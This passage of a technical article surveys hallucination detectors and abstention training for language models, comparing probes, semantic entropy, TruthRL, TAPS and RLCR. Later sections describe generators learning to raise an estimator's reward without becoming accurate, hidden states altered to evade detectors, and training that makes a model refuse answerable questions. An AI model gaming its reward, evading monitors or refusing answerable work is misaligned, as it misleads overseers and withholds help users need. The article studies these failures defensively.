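Elsewhere the labels are evenly split and the average is 0. With enough data, a broad class of models that generalise well will predict close to these averages for new cases. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 then releases every new case where the pattern applies, including the 1% that are exceptions. A model that only memorised its training examples would make detection trivial because it would be unsure about every new case, but it could not generalise.

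The proof covers a model mathematically related to very wide neural networks, and it concerns only confidence. It doesn't explain why the probe failed. Perhaps the hidden state strongly favors one answer in much the same way whether the model is guessing from a strong pattern or recalling a memorized answer.

High confidence is partly justified in these cases. At ρ = 0.9, the guess about a stranger is right about 90% of the time and would be released under Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 0.2. The proof counts any confident answer about an unseen case as a failure, even a correct one. Whether that standard is right depends on the use. A quiz player may accept a good guess from a surname, but an official checking someone's place of birth needs evidence about that person, and every error falls on someone who doesn't fit the pattern.

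To look for the effect in existing models, Wang and colleagues used SimpleQA questions with GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models, all now well behind the best. They measured how strongly Wikipedia links the names in a question with those in the model's answer:

overlap = articles that mention both ÷ articles that mention either

If 30 articles mention both names and 120 mention at least one, the overlap is 0.25. The models stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently when overlap was high. For the two smaller models, detection also got worse as overlap increased, and most detectors were barely better than guessing in the group with the highest overlap. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from planted patterns. Names that often appear together usually have a real connection, so some of these errors may be near misses that would be hard to catch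 anyway.

Common misconceptions have a similar effect. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested a score based on how much a model's hidden states vary over ten sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular myths, its AUROC was 0.27, worse than guessing, because the hidden states varied less when the model repeated a myth than when it answered correctly.

Kazei looked for a general sign of error inside Qwen3-1.7B using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into simpler features. Of 32,768 features, one appeared in every refusal and, when amplified, made the model begin its answers like refusals. No comparable feature marked wrong answers, and the strongest candidates reflected topic or phrasing. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variation in the hidden states, so it could have missed a signal, but the result is consistent with the model responding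 to questions it can't answer in the same way as to any others.

### Finding out what an estimator has learned

These failures have several possible causes, and a developer can test for each one separately.

An estimator may have learned which subjects or questions are hard rather than which answers are wrong. *HalluScan* (2026) found hallucination rates of 2.5% on commonsense questions and 93% on scientific ones. In an equal mixture of the two, a rule that flags every scientific question would have an AUROC of 0.95 without reading the answers. To test for this, a developer can train a simple classifier on the subject, length and wording of the question, as Kazei did, and see how much better the estimator predicts correctness. On Kazei's own questions, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B was only 2.4 points better than such a classifier, which is within the noise. A stricter test samples several answers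 to the same question, so that topic and difficulty can't help, and checks whether the right answers get lower risk scores than the wrong ones.

Changing the text can expose other shortcuts. According to Dubanowska and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2024 that SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance when they negated the statements it was judging. Deleting the source tests whether an estimator that compares answers with a source relies on it. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used a similar control on a probe that detects conflicts between a model's expectations and the information it receives about its tools. Without that information, the probe's accuracy fell to 51%, as expected if the probe relies on it. *UNMASK* (2026) automates the search for shortcuts in text classifiers. A language model suggests surface patterns and writes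 each as a short test that a program can run on any text. A later step checks the patterns with edited examples.

Noisy labels can make an estimator look worse than it is. If half of the answers are wrong and the labels are flipped at random at rate e, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − 2e)

Flipping 10% of labels at random lowers a true AUROC of 0.90 to a measured 0.82. Systematic labelling mistakes are more dangerous because the estimator can learn them, and a test that uses the same labeller will then give it a higher score for repeating them. To tell random errors from systematic ones, people can carefully relabel a few hundred randomly chosen test answers. If the estimator's score rises under the better labels, random errors were lowering its measured performance. If the score falls, the estimator has probably learned the labeller's systematic mistakes.

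More labels don't make up for labels of the wrong kind. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 trivia answers that a program had labelled by word overlap with a reference answer. On RAGTruth, these probes scored 0.16 to 0.24 lower than probes trained on 15,090 answers that people had checked against a source. Other differences between the probes explain some of that gap, but at least 0.08 remained after the largest difference was removed.

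A generator and an estimator can also make the same mistakes, since most language models learn from much of the same web text. To test for this, a developer can collect errors that the generator repeats under several phrasings and count how many the estimator fails to flag, then do the same with an estimator from a different model family. If each estimator misses 20% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the errors should get past both. If 15% get past both, the estimators share a weakness, and adding the second one will help very little.

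An estimator can also become out of date when the developer updates the generator. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained their probes without one generator's answers and estimated that this lowered AUROC on that generator by at most about 0.02. But all six generators date from 2023, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of an old model and a new one. The threshold transferred less well. For the two generators that hallucinated in only about 10% of their answers, the probe's F1 at the standard threshold was 0.40, compared with 0.76 overall. F1 tends to fall when errors are rare, but a threshold suited to an error-prone generator will also flag too many correct answers from a better one.

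Developers can test for this by keeping a fixed set of questions, having each new version of the generator answer them, and labeling a sample of the answers. If the estimator still ranks the answers well, the developer needs only a new threshold, plus a new calibration set for any statistical guarantee. If the ranking has become worse, the estimator needs retraining, preferably on the new generator's own answers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human traits such as deceit to language models, notes that probes trained on text a model didn't write can fail on text it did write.

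### Does a detector have to know the right answer?

Some critics argue that hallucination detection can't work even in principle. In their view, a generator invents an answer because it lacks the knowledge to give a correct one. A detector would need that knowledge to recognise the answer as false, and a system with such a detector could use it to answer the question instead. The critics add that the errors a detector misses will be the most plausible ones, which are also the most likely to mislead a person.

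The first part of this objection fails when there is a source to check against. In vLLM's Eiffel Tower example, the detector only has to detect a mismatch between the date in the answer and the date in the supplied data. A clerk with access to a court's register can likewise find out whether a cited case exists without knowing any law. Comparing a claim with a document is often much easier than finding the document and writing a good answer, so a small detector such as LettuceDetect can be useful for checking a far larger generator.

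An estimator without a source can still detect that the generator is guessing. In the earlier bridge example, semantic entropy did this without using the correct date. Withholding an answer requires less knowledge than replacing it, because evidence that the answer is unreliable is enough.

But neither method works when the source and the generator share the error. Suppose a reference book gives the wrong year for the bridge, and hundreds of websites have copied it. The generator learned the wrong year from those websites, and the search tool retrieves one of them. The answer matches its source, so it passes a faithfulness check. Semantic entropy misses the error too, as it does any consistent error, and a probe may not distinguish it from a well-remembered fact. The critics are right that something in the system must have access to the truth in this case, but that could be the town's own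 records rather than a better model, as long as the records don't depend on the book.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) give some idea of how often errors persist when the prompt changes in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When a model answered wrongly, they rephrased the question and varied the instructions and sampling settings, without adding any information. At least one version produced the right answer in 62% of cases, while every version produced a confident wrong answer in 36%. Kim and colleagues call these confident errors confabulations, though Farquhar and colleagues use that word for arbitrary guesses. The wrong answers to one question can differ, so semantic entropy could still detect some of them.

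When one of the instructions told the model to admit uncertainty, the share of errors that stayed confident and wrong in every version fell from 36% to 4%. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of these persistent errors on average, though the rate varied widely between detectors. They also missed 36% of the errors that rephrasing could correct. Per 100 wrong answers, they missed about 2 of the 4 persistent errors and 23 of the 64 correctable ones, so most of the confident errors they missed were on questions the model could have answered correctly.

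The proportions may differ for larger models or for subjects with poor sources. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal states were best at detecting stubborn errors, and those that relied on the model's wording were worst. Correcting these errors was even harder than detecting them. Methods that brought in outside knowledge fixed only about 20% of the errors they detected, possibly because that knowledge often didn't include the missing fact.

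## Is it better to train the model itself to abstain?

Selective answering uses a score and a threshold outside the generator to determine which answers the system releases. Abstention training instead teaches the generator to write "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. The finished system needs no estimator or threshold, and the same training can also improve the answers. But a developer who later wants a more cautious system may have to retrain the model.

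### Labels from the model's own mistakes

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, made training examples out of the questions a generator got right and wrong:

1. The generator answers every question in a training set once.
2. A program compares each answer with the reference answer. The training target is the reference answer followed by "I am sure" if the generator was right, or "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
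3. The generator trains on these targets.

After training, the model answers a question, and the system then uses a fixed prompt to ask whether it is sure. The system can treat "unsure" as an abstention. In one variant, the model is trained to admit ignorance on questions it answered incorrectly, instead of giving the reference answer.

R-Tuning's benefit varied by model and subject. With LLaMA 13B, R-Tuning and ordinary fine-tuning were about equally good at ranking right answers above wrong ones on familiar subjects (average precision of 94.4 and 94.0), but R-Tuning was much better on unfamiliar subjects (77.3 to 64.1). With LLaMA 7B, however, ordinary fine-tuning did better on unfamiliar subjects (78.1 to 74.6).

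The labels are noisy because they rest on a single answer. If the generator has a one-in-four chance of guessing a fact correctly, about a quarter of such questions will get the label "I am sure". The labels also describe the generator before training, so they go out of date as training changes what it can answer.

### Rewards for answers, abstentions and errors

Reinforcement learning doesn't need fixed labels. The generator writes several answers to each question, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more probable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Training then uses each answer's advantage:

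advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the generator answers a question twice, once wrongly and once with "I don't know". TruthRL gives these responses rewards of −1 and 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and the abstention +1. If the first answer had been right, the abstention would have had an advantage of −1. Training therefore discourages abstention when the generator finds a right answer and encourages it otherwise. If every response except a right answer earned −1, the wrong answer and the abstention would tie, and training on them would change nothing.

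The table shows average results, as percentages, for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions. Coverage and selective risk can be calculated from the shares of right and wrong answers.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents: none | 32.1 | 53.1 | 85.2 | 62.3 |
| No documents: right-or-wrong rewards | 36.7 | 63.3 | 100.0 | 63.3 |
| No documents: TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 51.5 | 39.8 |
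| Retrieved documents: none | 37.7 | 54.1 | 91.8 | 58.9 |
| Retrieved documents: right-or-wrong rewards | 52.2 | 47.7 | 99.9 | 47.7 |
| Retrieved documents: TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 63.2 | 29.7 |

With retrieved documents, TruthRL gave more right answers than the untrained model and about a third as many wrong ones. But it gave fewer right answers than a model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and a threshold on that model's answers would also have removed some errors. These figures alone don't show which approach is better at abstaining.

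### Why trained answer rates get stuck

In theory, a developer could control coverage by changing the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, answering is worthwhile when

2p − 1 > r, or p > (1 + r)/2

With abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, a model should therefore answer only when it is at least 25%, 50% or 75% confident, respectively. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained a separate TruthRL model with each of these rewards. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, coverage was 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7%. Across the three rewards, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. They also tried lower rewards. At −1, where abstaining is penalized as much as an error, the models answered nearly every question. Coverage dropped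 abruptly at −0.9 and changed little as the reward increased further.

Part of the problem is that training compares each response with the others in its group. *UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analyses rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed amount in between for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.5 and a group contains seven right answers and one abstention, the average reward is 0.94, so training discourages the abstention. If the seven answers are wrong instead, the average is 0.06 and training strongly favours the abstention. A model that is usually right may therefore stop abstaining, while one that is usually wrong may stop trying to answer. In the paper's mathematics experiments, Qwen3-8B abstained on almost no questions, while the weaker Llama 3.1 8B abstained on nearly all of them once the abstention reward reached 0.5.

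Zeng and colleagues' remedy compares right and wrong answers only with each other. An abstention's advantage is then γ times that of a right answer, where

γ = W/(U + W) × (1 − U) − R/(R + W) × U

and R, W and U are the shares of right, wrong and abstaining responses. With two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is 0.42, so training encourages abstention. With one right, one wrong and six abstentions, γ is −0.34, and training discourages it. This raised Llama's accuracy on the mathematics questions it answered from 19.1% to 28.5%, and Qwen's from 75.5% to 79.6%. It makes a collapse less likely, but it still gives the developer no direct way to choose the coverage.

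A model can also go silent on questions it knows. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen when training includes a KL penalty, which normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Let P be the probability that the model answers, v the corresponding log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), and v₀ their value before training. The combined effect of reward and penalty on v is

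P(1 − P) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

where m is the expected reward for answering and β is the strength of the penalty. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. Once the model almost never answers, it rarely earns a reward for a right answer, and the penalty that should restore its old behaviour has almost no effect either.

The collapse requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average. The same part of the model must decide whether to answer each question, so that losses on hard questions also suppress answers to easy ones. The model must also be able to abstain during training.

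Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B under these conditions and tracked 500 questions it could answer well. The median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter version also collapsed within ten steps, then began answering again after more than 6,000 steps, though that was a single run.

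Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards can cancel the size of the penalty for wrong answers. If one of eight responses is a wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. If the one answer is right instead, its advantage is +2.65. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, although a penalty of 9 should raise that threshold to 90%.

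Models probably don't usually end up refusing every question. Che and colleagues chose a training mix on which answering everything would lose points, and made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token. TruthRL's training data may have held enough answerable questions that answering everything would not lose points. The TruthRL models that Zhang and colleagues trained settled at 19% to 92% coverage, so a related but milder effect, or a different one, may explain why their coverage barely moved.

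### Training for honest confidence

Another kind of training has the model answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. The developer can then put a threshold on the stated number, so coverage stays adjustable. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the reward

C − (q − C)²

where q is the stated confidence and C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

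p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

If p is the probability that the answer is correct and q is the stated confidence, the expected score is highest when q = p, where it equals p². With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.45. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. Without the C at the start of the formula, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero.

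Damani and colleagues compared this method, RLCR, with several ways of adding an estimator to a model trained only for correctness. Every method used Qwen2.5-7B and was trained on HotpotQA questions, some of which had paragraphs needed for the answer removed. The table gives AUROC and calibration error, first on HotpotQA and then averaged over six other question sets.

| Source of confidence | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, other sets |
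|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the correctness-trained model | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Answer's token probabilities | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated by the RLCR model | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The separate classifier was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, so RLCR did better with one model instead of two. Its lead was larger on unfamiliar questions, where separate estimators often fail. Accuracy on HotpotQA was nearly the same, at 62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for training on correctness alone. One possible reason for the better transfer is that the RLCR model reasons in writing about its uncertainty before it gives a number, which the classifier doesn't do.

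Che and colleagues recommend the same general design as a fix for collapse, because a model that must always answer can't end up abstaining on everything. They suggest giving correctness a weight above 1. At a weight of exactly 1, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% has no incentive to improve, since p² is flat at p = 0. In their test with a weight of 2, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its confidence scores also improved. They read those scores with a linear probe instead of asking the model to write them, so the result supports a trained estimator as much as stated confidence.

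### Comparing the two approaches at equal coverage

A model trained to abstain has a fixed coverage, while selective answering can be set to any coverage by changing its threshold. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the threshold at which selective answering gave as many answers as the trained model, then compared the selective risk of the two.

At equal coverage, a method can have fewer errors only by giving better answers or by withholding more of the wrong ones. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong. The system withholds 30 answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors among the 70 released answers, a risk of 23%. If training corrects five of those 16 errors and the system still withholds the same 30 answers, the risk falls to 11 in 70, or 16%.

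In general, the errors left are the original errors, minus the net number that training corrects, minus the number withheld. Dividing by the number of answers released gives

risk = r₀/c − A − (1 − c)/c × D

- r₀ is the original error rate, here 0.40.
- c is the coverage, here 0.70.
- A is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number released, here 5/70, or 0.071.
- D is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong, here 24/30, or 0.80.

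In the example, this gives 0.571 − 0.071 − 0.343 = 0.157, or 16%. If two methods start from the same model and have the same coverage, they share the same r₀ and c, so any difference in risk must come from A or D.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to TruthRL with its standard rewards, using three models (Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B) and three factual question sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA). The outcome of the comparison depended heavily on the estimator.

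| Method | Withheld questions that were originally wrong (D) |
|---|---|
| Selective answering with token probabilities | 59.5% |
| Selective answering with P(True) | 74.8% |
| Selective answering with semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among repeated answers, was as good as TruthRL at choosing what to withhold. TruthRL's advantage came from better answers, with an average A of 5.1 percentage points. For example, with Qwen2.5 on TriviaQA, D was 86.8% for semantic entropy and 86.2% for TruthRL, but risk was 22.1% for semantic entropy and 16.2% for TruthRL. Comparing only those risks might have led to the conclusion that TruthRL was better at choosing when to abstain.

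### Training for accuracy and adding an estimator

If better answers explain the gap, a developer could train the generator only to answer accurately and leave abstention to an estimator. Zhang and colleagues call this Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select (TAPS). The generator gets +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. After training, an estimator scores the generator's answers, and a threshold determines which ones to release.

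The comparison covers TAPS, R-Tuning, UCPO and three versions of TruthRL, all trained from the same starting models on the same questions. The table shows average selective risk at the coverage of each abstention-trained model. The TruthRL row averages the three versions.

| Coverage set by | Abstention-trained model | Probe on the original model | TAPS with semantic entropy | TAPS with a probe |
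|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 27.4% | 31.4% | 27.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

TAPS with a probe had 1.5 percentage points lower risk than TruthRL on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Even a probe on the original model did better than abstention training with R-Tuning or UCPO.

Accuracy training raised the share of correct answers by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points but often weakened the generator's own confidence signals. For Llama in particular, token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking answers. A probe was less affected because Zhang and colleagues fitted a new one to the trained model's hidden states.

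TAPS's lead over TruthRL, 17 wins in 27 comparisons, is less secure than it looks. The three versions of TruthRL behaved so similarly that there were only about nine distinct comparisons for each method. Most of the lead also came from Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering. TAPS won all nine comparisons on that model, and its risk was 5.1 points lower. On the other two models together, it won eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. Its risk was about 0.7 points higher with Qwen2.5 and nearly the same with Llama.

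The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions from memory, so the result might not hold for long answers or much larger models. Zhang and colleagues also ran the rival methods themselves. They used five responses per question in training, while Zeng and colleagues had used eight and trained mostly on mathematics. UCPO might do better with more tuning for factual questions.

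Even so, the experiment weakens the main argument for abstention training. Developers who use it give up control over coverage, so it should bring some other benefit, but on these questions it helped only slightly or made results worse.

### Where training may still be better

With Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues also applied a probe to the answers that TruthRL chose to give. At low coverage on Natural Questions and PopQA, this combination was sometimes better than TAPS. On TriviaQA, the two were nearly equal. The combination can only lower coverage, because the system has no answer to release when TruthRL abstains. But this may not matter for an application that needs only a few, very reliable answers.

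Their comparison didn't include training that directly targets the trade-off between coverage and risk. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, use the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) as the training objective and report a substantially better trade-off than several other training methods, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. This approach makes sense in theory because training for accuracy doesn't reward a model for keeping its confidence informative, and the damage to Llama's confidence signals shows that this can be a problem in practice. A direct test against TAPS, with the same models and a newly fitted probe, would show how much the AURC objective adds.

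Abstention training also has a clearer advantage when a question lacks necessary information. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, studied reasoning models that detect a missing fact, make up a value for it and answer anyway. One unanswerable problem they used, about the cost of a payphone call, left out the initial rate. They instructed a frozen copy of the model to abstain if the problem was unanswerable, and trained the model itself, without that instruction, to match the copy's token probabilities.

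Ten training steps on this problem raised Qwen3-8B's success on unanswerable questions from 47.8% to 85.9%. With the instruction alone, it was 78.7%. Success on answerable questions fell from 92.1% to 89.1%. The trained model also stopped reasoning on unanswerable questions after about 1,600 tokens instead of 4,600, a reduction that an estimator can't achieve if it runs only on the finished answer.

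One example was enough because the model could already recognise that a fact was missing and only had to learn to act on it. When Li and Gu restored the missing rate and trained the 4-billion-parameter model on that version, the benefit disappeared. This training wouldn't help a model recognise which birthdays it has forgotten, because nothing in the question looks wrong.

The evidence from Terven and colleagues is inconclusive for cases where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Besides the selector described earlier, they trained Qwen3-14B to follow a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. They varied the size of the response groups, whether each question had one threshold or several, and whether the penalty followed the stated threshold or stayed fixed, but none of these changes brought a consistent gain. However, each run used only 504 questions, while the selector learned from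 2,000, so a longer run might have succeeded.

### When an estimator's score becomes the reward

Developers can also combine the two approaches by training the generator with an estimator's score as the reward. This avoids checking every training answer with a person or a search engine, but the generator may learn to raise the score without becoming more accurate.

The training design determines how much freedom a generator has to raise its reward without estimating uncertainty better. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, gave it very little. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much their meanings varied and converted the result into a probability of error. The model then received a finished answer and earned more reward the closer its stated uncertainty came to that probability. It couldn't change the answer or the target,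 so it could earn more only by predicting the target better.

Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate a measure of disagreement among repeated samples gave a calibration error of 7.2% on familiar questions, compared with 15.7% when the reward depended on whether the answer was right. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, the errors were 3.2% and 33.3%. The two methods ranked answers about equally well. After training, the model needs no repeated samples to estimate its uncertainty. But because it imitates disagreement, it will probably be overconfident about errors that the generator repeats every time.

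*Features as Rewards*, by researchers at the AI company Goodfire, gives its generator, Gemma 3 12B, much more freedom. When a probe flags a detail, the model can keep, retract or correct it. The reward is another probe's score for the retraction or correction, multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance. Using probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini 2.5 Pro check the same passages with web search.

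The complete system, which chose each correction from 32 attempts, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in its ordinary answers. Another 13 came from resolving flagged errors, and 35 came from placing corrections in the text as the model wrote, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The original Gemma, with the same monitoring and in-text corrections but no reinforcement learning, produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. Much of the benefit therefore came from acting on flagged errors during the answer rather than from using the probes as rewards.

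The Goodfire researchers guarded against the generator learning to fool its probes. During training, the reward probes read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the new text. Changes to the trained model's own hidden states therefore didn't affect the score unless the text changed too. This matters because Luke Bailey and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's hidden states can be altered to escape such detectors while its harmful behaviour continues.

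Even with a frozen probe, the generator can learn wording that the probe overrates, but the researchers found little sign of this. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it hadn't reduced its errors by saying less. Gemini rated its answers better in 50.9% of comparisons. When the probes picked the best of up to 256 corrections by the original model, the share that Gemini judged successful kept rising with the number of attempts. Picking the highest score from so many attempts should have exposed any obvious weakness in the probes.

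These checks share a limitation, which is that Gemini both labeled the probes' training data and graded the final results, using the same instructions and tools. If the probes had learned some of Gemini's mistakes, the generator could exploit those mistakes and the evaluation would count this as an improvement. The researchers checked labels by hand to reduce this risk, and they acknowledge that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

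Zhang and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by using one language model to grade answers during training and another for the final test. They also instructed both graders to reject placeholders such as "[person]", which a grader might otherwise accept as an answer. Human reviewers checked 300 of the final grades and found only one response wrongly marked as correct.

A developer who uses an estimator as a reward can watch for the same problem by independently checking a sample of answers throughout training. If the estimator's scores keep improving but the error rate in the sample doesn't, the generator is learning to produce answers that score well, whether or not they are correct. The developer should then stop training or replace the reward, and shouldn't use that estimator to decide which answers to release.
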